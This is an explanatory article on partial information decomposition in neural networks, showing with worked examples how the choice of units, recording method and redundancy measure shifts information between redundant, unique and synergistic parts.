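# How the choice of units shapes information decomposition in neural networks

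## What does it mean to decompose the information in a neural network?

Information decomposition divides up what several variables jointly reveal about another variable. Some of that information may be available from any one of them (redundant), from only one (unique), or only from several together (synergistic). *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (Williams and Beer, 2010) introduced the best-known method, partial information decomposition (PID), and included groups of neurons in the brain among its motivating examples. Applying PID to an artificial neural network requires first choosing its parts, which might be single neurons, groups of neurons, or directions in the high-dimensional space of neuron activations. This choice can change whether the same total information appears redundant or synergistic.

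### Layers, neurons, heads and experts

A neural network is a chain of numerical functions. The first layer computes a list of numbers from the input (such as the pixel values of an image), the second layer computes a new list from the first, and the last list is the output. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) write this as a⁽ˡ⁾ = f⁽ˡ⁾(a⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾), where a⁽⁰⁾ is the input and a⁽ˡ⁾ is the list of numbers, or activations, that layer l computes. A list of n numbers is also a vector, a point in a space of n dimensions. We can therefore describe a layer by its individual coordinates or by directions that combine several coordinates, and much of the disagreement over units is about which description to use.

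Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Every layer adds to this vector the output of an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and the output of a feed-forward block, or MLP, which works on each token separately (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*). The attention block contains several attention heads that run in parallel, each with its own weights. The feed-forward block multiplies the token's vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) defines a neuron as one of the numbers between the two matrix multiplications. Some models replace the single feed-forward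 block with many parallel ones, called experts, and a small router sends each token to a few of them.

Researchers often study what a unit does by ablating it, which means removing or overwriting its activity to see what changes in the output. Zero ablation sets the activity to 0, which is simple but can leave the network with activations unlike any it normally produces. Mean ablation replaces the activity with its average over a dataset.

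Even high mutual information between a layer's activations and a model's behavior shows only that the activations predict the behavior. Testing whether the layer causes the behavior requires an intervention, such as ablation. Joshi and colleagues use the example of a model refusing harmful requests. If a layer's activations predict whether the model will refuse, then refusal can be decoded from that layer. But the layer may not cause the refusal, because something earlier in the network could drive both the activations and the refusal.

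### Why a single neuron is a doubtful unit

The neuron seems like the natural unit to start with, and for some neurons this works well. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers who inspected recurrent language networks by hand in 2015 and 2016 found neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets or line length. The survey also discusses Geoffrey Hinton's 1986 work, which allowed for a concept to be spread over many units, none of which represents it alone.

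Many neurons have no simple description. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) describes two from the penultimate layer of ResNet50, an image classifier. One responded strongly to lipstick and wild boars. The other fired for clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks. Researchers call a neuron with several unrelated meanings polysemantic.

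The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. A feature here is a direction in activation space that stands for one property of the input. A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) points out that the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. By using directions that overlap slightly, a network can represent far more features than it has neurons. The overlap causes interference, since one active feature looks like slight activity in others. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that interference stays low when features are rare, because most of the features that could interfere with each other are then not active on the same input.

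Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in a small network trained to pass five features of unequal importance through two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network represented the two most important ones along perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature at full strength registers at about 0.31 on each neighbour, and the network must filter out this interference or tolerate it. However the pentagon is rotated, each of the two coordinates responds to at least four of the five features, so one coordinate isn't enough to identify a feature. Elhage and colleagues call it very unclear how far this carries over to large networks.

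A layer's coordinates can also be arbitrary. Rotating the layer's activations and building the reverse rotation into the next layer's weights changes what every coordinate means, but the network still computes exactly the same function if nothing nonlinear happens in between. The coordinates of the residual stream are arbitrary in this way, but those of the feed-forward block are not, because its nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. The neurons therefore form what Elhage and colleagues call a privileged basis, which makes features more likely to align with neurons but doesn't guarantee that they will.

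Arora and colleagues recently found that neurons can explain a model's behavior more compactly than earlier comparisons suggested. They tested subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the verb should be "does" and not "do". They ranked neurons by their estimated influence on that choice, kept the top ones and mean-ablated the rest. About 200 neurons, counting the same neuron at two token positions twice, came close to reproducing the full model's preference. The same number of features from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, did no better. Neurons had looked worse in earlier comparisons partly because those comparisons used the output of the feed-forward block, after the second matrix, where the coordinates are no longer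 privileged and a circuit needs roughly a hundred times as many of them. Still, a short list of neurons for one task does not show that each has one meaning, since a neuron on that list may do something unrelated in another sentence.

### Entropy and mutual information

Claude Shannon's information theory measures uncertainty as entropy. If a variable Y takes the value y with probability p(y), its entropy is

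H(Y) = Σ p(y) log₂ (1/p(y)),

the average surprise of learning its value, in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a choice among four equally likely outcomes has 2. The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, once one knows X:

H(Y|X) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ (1/p(y|x)).

Mutual information is the difference between the two, the amount by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y:

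I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X).

*Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* (Wibral, Lizier and Priesemann, 2014) describes a thought experiment in which a screen shows one of four equally likely pictures: nothing, a short bar at one spot, a short bar at a second spot, or a long bar over both. Neurons X₁ and X₂ fire whenever a bar covers the first spot, and neuron X₃ fires whenever a bar covers the second. The target Y, the variable that the neurons are to predict, is the picture, so H(Y) = 2 bits. Knowing whether X₁ fires leaves two equally likely pictures, so H(Y|X₁) = 1 bit and I(X₁;Y) = 1 bit. X₂ and X₃ also carry 1 bit each about Y. Together, the three neurons identify the picture, so their joint information is 2 bits, although their individual amounts add up to 3.

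The lost bit is easy to find, since X₁ and X₂ always agree. Observing both tells an experimenter no more than observing either.

### Four atoms and three equations

PID turns that bookkeeping into a general scheme. For two sources it divides the joint information into four atoms:

I(X₁,X₂;Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S.

R is redundant information, which one can get from either source. U₁ and U₂ are unique information, which only the one source or only the other carries. S is synergistic information, which one can get only from both together. Each source on its own yields its unique part and the redundant part:

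I(X₁;Y) = R + U₁
I(X₂;Y) = R + U₂

Each atom has a minimal example. X₁ and X₂ in the picture experiment are purely redundant because they are two copies of one bit. For unique information, Williams and Beer use one source that copies the target and another that never varies. The standard example of synergy is exclusive-or, a function of two bits that equals 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Wibral and colleagues build it by adding a downstream neuron N that fires for either short bar but not for the long bar or the empty screen. Knowing only X₁ or only X₃ leaves a 50% chance that N fires, while knowing both determines whether it does.

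In the table "first" and "second" are the two sources, and all values are in bits.

| Case | First alone | Second alone | Both | R | U₁ | U₂ | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of the target | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One copy, one constant | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Exclusive-or | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Two independent bits, target is the pair | 1 | 1 | 2 | r | 1 − r | 1 − r | r |

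The last row is where the trouble starts. There are three equations for four unknowns. In the first three rows the requirement that no atom be negative happens to leave a single solution. In the last, which describes neurons X₁ and X₃ and the picture, any r between 0 and 1 satisfies all three equations. Perhaps each neuron contributes a unique bit, or perhaps there is a bit of redundancy and a bit of synergy. Mutual information cannot settle it, because subtracting the two single-source equations from the first leaves only

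I(X₁,X₂;Y) − I(X₁;Y) − I(X₂;Y) = S − R.

*Exploration of synergistic and redundant information sharing* (Barrett, 2014) calls this difference the net synergy. A net synergy of zero can mean that synergy and redundancy are both absent or both large.

So one has to add a redundancy measure, a formula that fixes how much information counts as shared. The other atoms then follow from the equations. The simplest is minimum mutual information (MMI), which takes the smaller of the two single-source values:

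R = min{ I(X₁;Y), I(X₂;Y) }.

Suppose one unit carries 0.3 bits about the target, another carries 0.5, and the two together carry 0.6. MMI gives 0.3 bits of redundancy, no unique information for the weaker unit, 0.2 bits of unique information for the stronger, and 0.1 bits of synergy. Under MMI, the weaker source never has unique information, and the synergy is always the information it adds to what the stronger source provides.

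Barrett proved that when the variables jointly follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution and the target is a single number, every measure that computes redundancy only from how each source separately relates to the target reduces to MMI. His formulas also show that two units can have synergy even when the target is just their sum plus noise. If two uncorrelated Gaussian units each have a correlation of 0.5 with the target, each carries about 0.21 bits of information about it and the pair carries 0.50, so MMI gives 0.21 bits of redundancy and 0.29 of synergy. If the units also have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, the synergy drops to 0.08 but the redundancy stays at 0.21. MMI redundancy therefore doesn't measure how similarly the two units behave.

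MMI is harder to justify outside the Gaussian case. In the last row of the table, it gives r = 1, so two neurons that respond to different spots on the screen appear fully redundant, while another measure, by Bertschinger and colleagues, gives r = 0.

### What one has to choose before measuring anything

Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, argue that researchers who call an AI system "more than the sum of its parts" should back the claim with partial information decomposition (PID). They acknowledge that the parts, the target, the timescale and the redundancy measure are "not given by the theory". In a language model, they note, a "part" could be a neuron, an attention head, an expert or a layer.

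The equations work with any choice of units, so X₁ can be a single neuron or a group of ten thousand. Recoding the parts can change the atoms without changing the joint information. The number of atoms also grows faster than exponentially with the number of sources, and Riedl and Rosas put the limit of the full calculation at five sources. An analysis that starts from thousands of neurons therefore has to merge them, sample them or take them a few at a time.

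The recorded signal, meaning the number or vector that stands for a unit's activity, should be added to their list. A neuron's activity is already a number, but an attention head outputs a vector, and one study of attention heads that they discuss recorded only the vector's length. If a head outputs (3, 4) on one token and (5, 0) on the next, the recorded value is 5 both times, and any information in the vector's direction is lost before the analysis begins. Wibral and colleagues describe a worse version of this problem in neuroscience. The timing of a neuron's spikes and their rate could each carry no information about a stimulus alone but be informative together, so an experimenter who drops the one that seems useless also loses the synergy between them.

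The choice of target matters just as much. Neurons X₁ and X₃ carry purely synergistic information about the downstream neuron N, but with the same activity, each carries a full bit about the picture. In a trained network, the target might be a class label, the next token or the units' own later state. If it is their later state, one also has to specify the time lag, called the timescale.

Riedl and Rosas leave these choices to researchers, but ask them to give a theoretical reason for each one and to test whether the result holds with a second kind of unit, a second target, a different lag, or a redundancy measure from another family. They also suggest running the whole procedure on toy cases with known answers, such as the exclusive-or and the copied bit, to check that it recovers the right atoms.

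## Why do synergy and redundancy change when the units change?

Choosing units is much like choosing coordinates. Suppose a layer has two neurons, X₁ and X₂. We can describe its activity by the two neurons' values or by their sum and difference, and we can compute either pair from the other. A reversible change like this, called an invertible recoding, cannot change how much information the whole layer carries about a target, but it can turn synergistic information into unique or redundant information.

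### Recoding within a unit and across units

The joint information stays the same because the recoding is invertible. Let Z be the recoded activity. Z is a function of X₁ and X₂, so it cannot carry more information about Y than they do, and I(Z;Y) cannot exceed I(X₁,X₂;Y). Because the recoding is invertible, X₁ and X₂ are also functions of Z, so I(X₁,X₂;Y) cannot exceed I(Z;Y), and the two are equal.

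Suppose the recoding handles each unit separately, so that Z₁ is a relabelling of X₁ alone and Z₂ of X₂ alone. The same argument applies to each unit, so I(Z₁;Y) = I(X₁;Y) and I(Z₂;Y) = I(X₂;Y). All three mutual informations in the PID equations keep their values, so the atoms could change only if the redundancy measure depended on the labels. MMI doesn't, since it uses only the two single-unit values. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) compares 19 redundancy measures and finds that such relabelling affects none of them. *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues, 2025) calls this property re-encoding invariance and explains that existing measures have it because they use only the probabilities of outcomes, not their labels. For continuous activations, *A partial information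 decomposition for discrete and continuous variables* (2021) proves it for the shared exclusions measure.

So doubling a neuron's activity or flipping its sign leaves every atom unchanged. Recording only the length of an attention head's output may change the atoms, because the full output can't be recovered from its length.

Matthias and colleagues regard this invariance as the least negotiable property of a decomposition. They argue that our uncertainty about tomorrow's temperature should not depend on whether we measure it in Celsius or Fahrenheit. But they prove that no decomposition can have this invariance, atoms that are never negative, and a chain rule for the target. Under the chain rule, the redundant information about a two-part target is the redundant information about one part plus that about the other part once the first is known. Liardi and colleagues describe a dissenting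 proposal by Chicharro to give up the invariance for the target, so that redundancy could depend on what the target consists of.

The guarantee no longer holds once Z₁ depends on both X₁ and X₂. The joint information still cannot change, but Z₁ alone may carry more or less information about the target than X₁ did, so the net synergy can change. This is true for any redundancy measure, because the net synergy does not depend on which one is used.

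### One bit that is synergistic, unique or redundant

Let X₁ and X₂ be independent fair bits and let the target Y be their exclusive-or. As before, X₁ and X₂ together carry 1 bit of information about Y, all of it synergy. Here are the four equally likely cases, along with two other ways to describe the same pair of bits. One uses V = X₁ xor X₂ and W = X₂, and the other uses their sum and difference, X₁ + X₂ and X₁ − X₂.

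| X₁ | X₂ | Y | V | W | X₁ + X₂ | X₁ − X₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

No two rows share the same V and W, so this recoding is invertible. V always equals Y, which gives I(V;Y) = 1. W is 0 in one of the two rows where Y = 0 and in one of the two where Y = 1, which gives I(W;Y) = 0. The PID equations become

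R + U_V = 1
R + U_W = 0
R + U_V + U_W + S = 1.

If no atom can be negative, R and U_W must both be 0. Then U_V = 1 and S = 0, so the whole bit is unique to V.

The decomposition changes again when the units are the sum and the difference. The sum is 1 exactly when Y = 1, and the difference is 0 exactly when Y = 0, so each carries the full bit about Y on its own. The joint information is still 1 bit, so all of it is now redundant, with R = 1 and the other atoms equal to 0.

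The relation between the two pairs of units is symmetrical, although V may look like a cheat because it has the answer built in. V and W are independent fair bits, just as X₁ and X₂ are. Recoding removes the synergy about Y but creates synergy about X₁. If X₁ were the target, the information about it would be unique to one unit in the original description. In the new description, X₁ = V xor W, so the same information would be a full bit of synergy.

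We also can't tell from the statistics which description matches the mechanism because, as Liardi and colleagues point out, different mechanisms can produce the same probability distribution. One circuit might draw X₁ and X₂ at random and compute Y as their exclusive-or, while another draws X₁ and Y at random and computes X₂ as their exclusive-or. Both produce the same four combinations of X₁, X₂ and Y, each a quarter of the time.

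Merging the two neurons into a single unit M = (X₁, X₂) also removes the synergy, because M carries the whole bit and with only one source there is nothing to divide. If the analysis includes a third unit, the bit is unique to M when that unit carries no information about Y, and redundant when it is a copy of Y. Merging V and W would produce M again under other labels, so a merged unit does not depend on which variables describe its inside. However, the decomposition can no longer detect any synergy within it.

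*A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations* (Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) puts a limit on this effect. It summarizes a decomposition by its representational complexity, the average number of units one must observe together to obtain a piece of information. Merging neurons into groups of d can lower this average by at most a factor of d. For a purely synergistic bit in two neurons, merging them lowers the average from 2 to 1, the largest drop the bound allows for d = 2.

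### Rotating two Gaussian units

The exclusive-or is an unusual function, but plain addition shows the same effect. Let X₁ and X₂ be independent Gaussian units with variance 1, and let Y = X₁ + X₂ + noise, where the noise also has variance 1. For Gaussian variables, mutual information is half the logarithm of a ratio, the variance of the target divided by the variance that remains once one knows the source. Y has variance 3. Knowing X₁ or X₂ leaves a variance of 2, and knowing both leaves only the noise, with variance 1. So

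I(X₁;Y) = I(X₂;Y) = ½ log₂(3/2) = 0.292 bits
I(X₁,X₂;Y) = ½ log₂(3/1) = 0.792 bits.

Under MMI the redundancy is 0.292 bits, neither unit has unique information, and the remaining 0.5 bits are synergy.

Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees:

A = (X₁ + X₂)/√2
B = (X₁ − X₂)/√2.

A and B are again independent Gaussians with variance 1. Since X₁ + X₂ = √2 A, the target is Y = √2 A + noise. Knowing A leaves only the noise, so A carries all 0.792 bits. B doesn't appear in the formula and carries nothing. Redundancy and synergy are both zero, and everything is unique to A. A rotation half as large gives values in between:

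| Rotation | First axis alone | Second axis alone | Both | Redundant | Unique to first axis | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.292 | 0.292 | 0.792 | 0.292 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 22.5° | 0.607 | 0.074 | 0.792 | 0.074 | 0.533 | 0.185 |
| 45° | 0.792 | 0 | 0.792 | 0 | 0.792 | 0 |

This does not result from choosing MMI, since Barrett's proof that a whole class of measures reduces to MMI covers this case. Even without a redundancy measure, the net synergy of X₁ and X₂ is 0.792 − 0.292 − 0.292 = 0.208 bits, so any decomposition without negative atoms must assign them at least that much synergy. It must assign no synergy to A and B.

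The best rotation also depends on the target. If Y were X₁ − X₂ plus noise, all the information would lie in B. If Y were X₁ plus noise, all 0.5 bits would be unique to X₁, and rotating the axes by 45 degrees would turn them into 0.208 bits of redundancy and 0.292 bits of synergy. The coordinates of a transformer's residual stream are arbitrary in the same way, so a measured synergy between two of them may reflect only the angle of the axes. The amounts will differ from those in this example because real activations are neither independent nor exactly Gaussian.

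### Two codes for the same label

A recoding can also change the number of units. Ehrlich and colleagues compare two ways for a layer of on-off neurons to represent one of 16 equally likely labels. A one-hot code has 16 neurons, one per label, and only the current label's neuron is on. A binary code has four neurons, one for each binary digit of the label's number. Both identify the label exactly, so both carry 4 bits about it, and each can be converted into the other. But the average number of neurons needed is 1 for the one-hot code and 1.67 for the binary code.

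The one-hot value is 1 because seeing the one active neuron is enough to identify any label. In the binary code, identifying a label takes all four neurons, but the average is well below 4 because smaller groups of neurons already reveal part of the answer. For example, the last digit alone shows whether the label is odd or even.

It is less obvious why the binary code should score above 1 at all, when each neuron supplies a different digit. The answer lies in the redundancy measure. With only two digits, this is the case of two independent bits whose target is the pair, where the equations allow any redundancy r between 0 and 1 bit. The redundant and unique atoms need one neuron each and the synergy needs two, so the average is

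[r + 2(1 − r) + 2r] / 2 = 1 + r/2.

Ehrlich and colleagues measure redundancy by shared exclusions, meaning the information gained by ruling out the possibilities that both observations exclude. If the digits are 0 and 1, seeing the first rules out 10 and 11, and seeing the second rules out 00 and 10. Only 10 is ruled out by both. Excluding it raises the probability of the true label from 1/4 to 1/3, which is worth log₂(4/3) = 0.415 bits, the redundancy that Matthias and colleagues also report for this case. The formula then gives 1.21, matching the value that Ehrlich and colleagues found for four labels in binary. Under the measure by Bertschinger and colleagues, r = 0 and two independent digits involve no synergy, so the formula would give exactly 1.

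MMI even reverses the ranking of the codes. For four labels in binary, r = 1 and the average is 1.5. In a one-hot code for the same labels, any one neuron reveals 0.81 bits, any two reveal 1.5 and any three reveal all 2. So under MMI, 0.81 bits need one neuron, another 0.69 need two and the last 0.5 need three, for an average of 1.84. The two measures disagree because shared exclusions credits whichever neuron is on, while MMI measures what a neuron chosen in advance reveals on average. A claim that one code is more synergistic than another is therefore incomplete without a stated redundancy measure, even when the units are clear.

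### Is synergy then arbitrary?

An analyst can remove or create synergy at will by changing the units. For any network and any target, the analyst can define a single unit that holds the probability of each target value given everything in the layer. That unit carries all the joint information about the target, so no synergy remains. To create synergy, the analyst can take a bit that one unit carries and replace it with its exclusive-or with an unrelated fair bit from another unit, so that recovering the original bit requires both units. This raises a serious objection to findings that a layer is synergistic, because they seem to describe the analyst's choice of units rather than the network.

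Riedl and Rosas recommend repeating the analysis with other units. This helps but is not enough, because some recoding always removes the synergy, so no finding of synergy can hold for every set of units. Researchers also need a reason to rule some recodings out.

One such reason is what the next layer can use. Ehrlich and colleagues point out that a layer must transform information as well as pass it on, so that later processing can use it. A typical neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as a threshold. If its inputs are V and W, it can compute the exclusive-or by putting all its weight on V. If they are X₁ and X₂, no threshold on a weighted sum gets more than three of the four cases right, so the network needs another layer. The synergy between X₁ and X₂ therefore corresponds to computation the network still has to do. The sum X₁ + X₂ carries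 the full bit, but the network still has to do that computation because a single threshold can't separate 1 from both 0 and 2.

In the Gaussian example, the synergy doesn't make the information harder for the network to extract. A neuron that gives X₁ and X₂ equal weights computes √2 A, which carries all 0.792 bits, in one step. A layer that takes weighted sums can use any rotation of the axes equally well. Considering what a later layer can read therefore helps us choose between codes that differ by a nonlinear function, but not between sets of axes within a subspace. What can be read may also differ between components, since each attention head reads the residual stream through its own weights.

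Another option is to count anything one can ablate separately as a unit. This excludes little in a network running on a computer. Zeroing A is as easy as zeroing X₁. If the activations are (3, 1), subtracting their component along A leaves (1, −1). One can also set V to 0 without changing W by copying X₂ into X₁. But the criterion does exclude units that cannot vary independently. When five features share two dimensions, as in the pentagon of Elhage and colleagues, removing the activity along one feature's direction also changes the readings for the others.

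The standard of separate ablation can also favor units that are harder to read. In the binary code, flipping any neuron produces another valid label. In the one-hot code, silencing the active neuron leaves a pattern that stands for no label, and switching on a second neuron produces two labels at once. The binary neurons are therefore better units by this standard. But the one-hot neurons are easier to read, because a later neuron can answer any yes-or-no question about the label by adding up the neurons for the "yes" labels. Adding up binary neurons is not enough to determine whether the first two digits differ, because that is an exclusive-or.

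Physical failure gives a firmer answer where it applies. Riedl and Rosas note that the failure of even one element can disrupt synergistic information. In *From Babel to Boole*, Gutknecht, Makkeh and Wibral (2023) introduce the related idea of vulnerable information, which is information that at least one source lacks and that could therefore be lost if the other sources were lost. For two sources, it is the sum of the unique and synergistic parts. Suppose two cells, X₁ and X₂, together encode an exclusive-or. All of the information is then vulnerable, and the death of either cell destroys it. Described by their sum and difference, the same cells seem to hold the bit redundantly, with no vulnerable information. That description would be badly misleading, because the death of one cell ruins both the sum and the difference.

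This is a good argument for treating cells, or regions with a shared blood supply, as units of a brain. It applies poorly to artificial networks, whose neurons are numbers in a computer's memory. Those neurons fail together when they share a chip or server, and engineers can spread the same network over different chips without changing its output. The exception is networks trained with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons at each training step. These networks have to learn to work when individual neurons are missing, which makes the single neuron a natural unit for questions about robustness.

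When many choices of units satisfy a criterion, a researcher can report how much the result varies among them. For the two Gaussian units, the joint information is 0.792 bits at every rotation, but the synergy under MMI ranges from 0 to 0.5 bits, with the neurons X₁ and X₂ giving the maximum. In a trained network, comparing the chosen units with random rotations of the same layer can show whether the chosen units are unusual.

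## What else must be fixed before the information can be measured?

The examples so far used bits and noisy Gaussian variables, which carry a finite amount of information. Activations in a trained network are usually real numbers without noise, and their mutual information with the input is often infinite, or the same whatever the network has learned. To get a useful number, a researcher has to decide how to record each unit's activity and then which redundancy measure to apply. Either decision can change the balance of redundancy and synergy even when the units stay the same.

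### Why exact activations carry too much information

Most networks are deterministic, so the input determines every digit of every activation. If the inputs vary continuously and the neurons apply a smooth, always increasing function such as tanh, the mutual information between the input and the layer is infinite, because each activation is a real number with infinitely many digits.

Now suppose the inputs come from a dataset of n distinct, equally likely examples. Each example almost always produces its own pattern of activations, so observing the layer identifies the example, and the mutual information is log₂ n bits whatever the weights are. Goldfeld and colleagues describe both cases in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). With the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with 0, the mutual information can be lower because several inputs can produce the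 same activations.

For a decomposition, the consequences are worse. A single tanh neuron with typical weights also takes a different value for each of the n examples. If every example has one label, that neuron alone determines the label Y and carries all H(Y) bits about it, as does every other neuron. The PID equations for any two neurons become

R + U₁ = H(Y)
R + U₂ = H(Y)
R + U₁ + U₂ + S = H(Y).

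If no atom can be negative, the only solution is R = H(Y), with every other atom equal to 0. All the information is then redundant, whether or not the network is trained. A decomposition can therefore distinguish between networks only if the recorded values are less exact than the activations.

### The dispute over binned activations

In *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017), Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby made activation values less exact by sorting them into bins. They were testing the idea that a network learns to keep information about the label and discard the rest of the input. Using 4,096 equally likely input patterns, they sorted each activation into one of 30 equal bins between −1 and 1, then computed how much information a whole layer's binned activations carried about the input and about the label. Across 50 random initializations, they reported a first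 phase in which both quantities rose and a second in which the information about the input fell. They called this fall compression and linked it to the network's success on new data.

By the argument above, the true information about the input in a tanh layer would have stayed at log₂ 4096 = 12 bits throughout, but binning can still produce apparent compression. Suppose a tanh neuron multiplies its input by a weight, and the input is equally likely to be −2, −1, 1 or 2. With a weight of 0.5, the activations are −0.76, −0.46, 0.46 and 0.76, which fall into four different bins and give 2 bits. If training raises the weight to 3, the two positive inputs give 0.995 and 0.99999, which both fall into the top bin, and the two negative inputs both fall into the bottom one. The binned information drops to 1 bit, although the four activations are still different.

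ReLU has no upper limit for activations to cluster near. Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) recount in *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* that Saxe and colleagues found compression in tanh networks but not in ReLU networks, which still did well on new data. Goldfeld and colleagues then argued that information that is constant or infinite cannot be compressed. Ehrlich and colleagues conclude that the binned values at best measure how tightly activations cluster. Clustering is a real property of a network, but it doesn't mean the network has lost the information, because the next layer receives the original activations, not the bins.

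Binned estimates of mutual information can even rise from one layer to the next, which true mutual information cannot do. Under the data processing inequality, a later layer cannot contain more information about the input than the layer that feeds it. Suppose two inputs produce activations of 0.50 and 0.51, which fall in the same bin. If the next neuron multiplies by 20 and subtracts 10, these become 0 and 0.2, and tanh maps them to values in different bins. The binned information about which input occurred rises from 0 bits to 1.

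Binning also changes the atoms. In the previous section, the sum and difference of two bits each carried the full bit about the bits' exclusive-or, so that information was redundant. Suppose we keep the same network and units but record only whether the sum and the difference are above 0. The sum is above 0 in three of the four cases and the difference in one. Each record then carries 0.31 bits about the exclusive-or, and together they carry 0.5, half the original bit. MMI splits this into 0.31 bits of redundancy and 0.19 bits of synergy, though there was no synergy before binning.

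Researchers still bin activations because binning is fast. Westphal and colleagues do so to follow information throughout training, where other estimators would be too slow and unstable. They say they want relative trends, not exact values. That defense is weaker when the trend itself is in question, because the downward trend in the tanh example came entirely from the bins.

### Making the information finite

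One remedy is to add random noise to every activation, as Goldfeld and colleagues did. Activations that differ by much less than the noise become hard to tell apart, so the information is finite and depends on the weights. If a Gaussian activation has variance 1 and the noise has variance 0.01, the noisy value carries ½ log₂(1 + 1/0.01) = 3.33 bits about the original.

Choosing a neuron as the unit also means choosing its scale. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's activity by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's function unchanged, but with the same noise the neuron now carries 6.64 bits. If the noise is present whenever the network runs, the difference is real, because the noise obscures less of the larger signal. If the analyst adds the noise only for the measurement, the difference reflects an arbitrary scale. Rescaling a neuron therefore preserves its measured information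 only if the noise is scaled by the same factor.

Ehrlich and colleagues instead train networks whose activations can take only a few values, using the image collections MNIST and CIFAR10. A neuron with eight levels can carry at most 3 bits. Unlike bins applied afterwards, these levels are all that the next layer receives, so the data processing inequality holds. However, the results describe a low-precision network, which may have learned a different solution from an ordinary one. Rounding also ties the analysis to neurons, because rounding two neurons and then rotating the axes gives different values from rotating first and then rounding. Noise of equal strength in every direction does not depend on the choice of axes.

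A third approach keeps the exact activations but treats them as jointly Gaussian. The researcher estimates variances and correlations from the data and puts them into formulas such as those for the rotated units in the previous section. This works with modest amounts of data, but it captures only linear relationships. If the two bits in the exclusive-or example are coded as −1 and 1, their product determines the target. Neither bit correlates with the target, so the Gaussian formula gives zero information for each bit and for the pair, although the pair determines the target. The method can therefore detect synergy that comes from adding units together but misses it in exclusive-or, the purest example. The estimated information also becomes infinite again when the target is an exact weighted sum of the units.

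Usable information, which Xu and colleagues proposed in 2019, limits the reader instead of the signal. One first chooses a family of predictors, for example all those that take a weighted sum and convert it to a probability. The usable information in X about Y is

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X),

where V is the family and H_V is the lowest average surprise that any predictor in it can reach, first without X and then with it. If V contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information.

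For predictors that use weighted sums, the two bits X₁ and X₂ contain no usable information about their exclusive-or. Their sum and difference contain none either, since any weighted sum of those is also a weighted sum of X₁ and X₂. But if the bits are recoded as V and W, where V equals the exclusive-or, the pair contains the whole bit. An invertible recoding can therefore change the total usable information in the pair, though it can never change the mutual information. Usable information is defined to allow this because a network's later layers often make information easier to read without adding any. The unit is then a part of the network together with a predictor, and two studies can get different results for the same part because one trained a stronger predictor.

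### Recording only a vector's length

The study of attention heads mentioned earlier recorded only the length of each head's output vector. Length doesn't change when the axes are rotated, so the result doesn't depend on arbitrary coordinates. But discarding direction can change the decomposition as well as lower the total information measured.

Suppose two heads each output a two-dimensional vector. Both vectors point along the first axis when the target is 0 and along the second when it is 1. Each vector has length 1 or 2, and the four cases below are equally likely.

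| Target | First head | Second head | First length | Second length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | (0, 1) | (0, 2) | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | (0, 2) | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 |

The direction of either vector determines the target, so the full vectors carry 1 bit redundantly. A single length gives no information about the target, because each length occurs equally often with both target values. The two lengths together determine the target, which is 0 exactly when they are equal. The joint information is still 1 bit, but if no atoms are negative, it is all synergy.

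If the lengths varied independently of each other and of the target, the recorded information would be 0. So a head with a low value may still be informative, and the heads' full outputs may not be synergistic even if their lengths are.

### Two independent bits and four decompositions

Even after the recording is fixed, the choice of redundancy measure can completely change the answer. The standard test case is the two-bit copy from earlier, in which the sources are two independent bits, X₁ and X₂, and the target is the pair (X₁, X₂).

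MMI finds 1 bit of redundancy there, which leaves no unique information and 1 bit of synergy. According to Liardi and colleagues, Harder and colleagues objected to the same result from Williams and Beer's original measure. The two bits provide the same amount of information, but one reveals the first half of the target and the other the second half.

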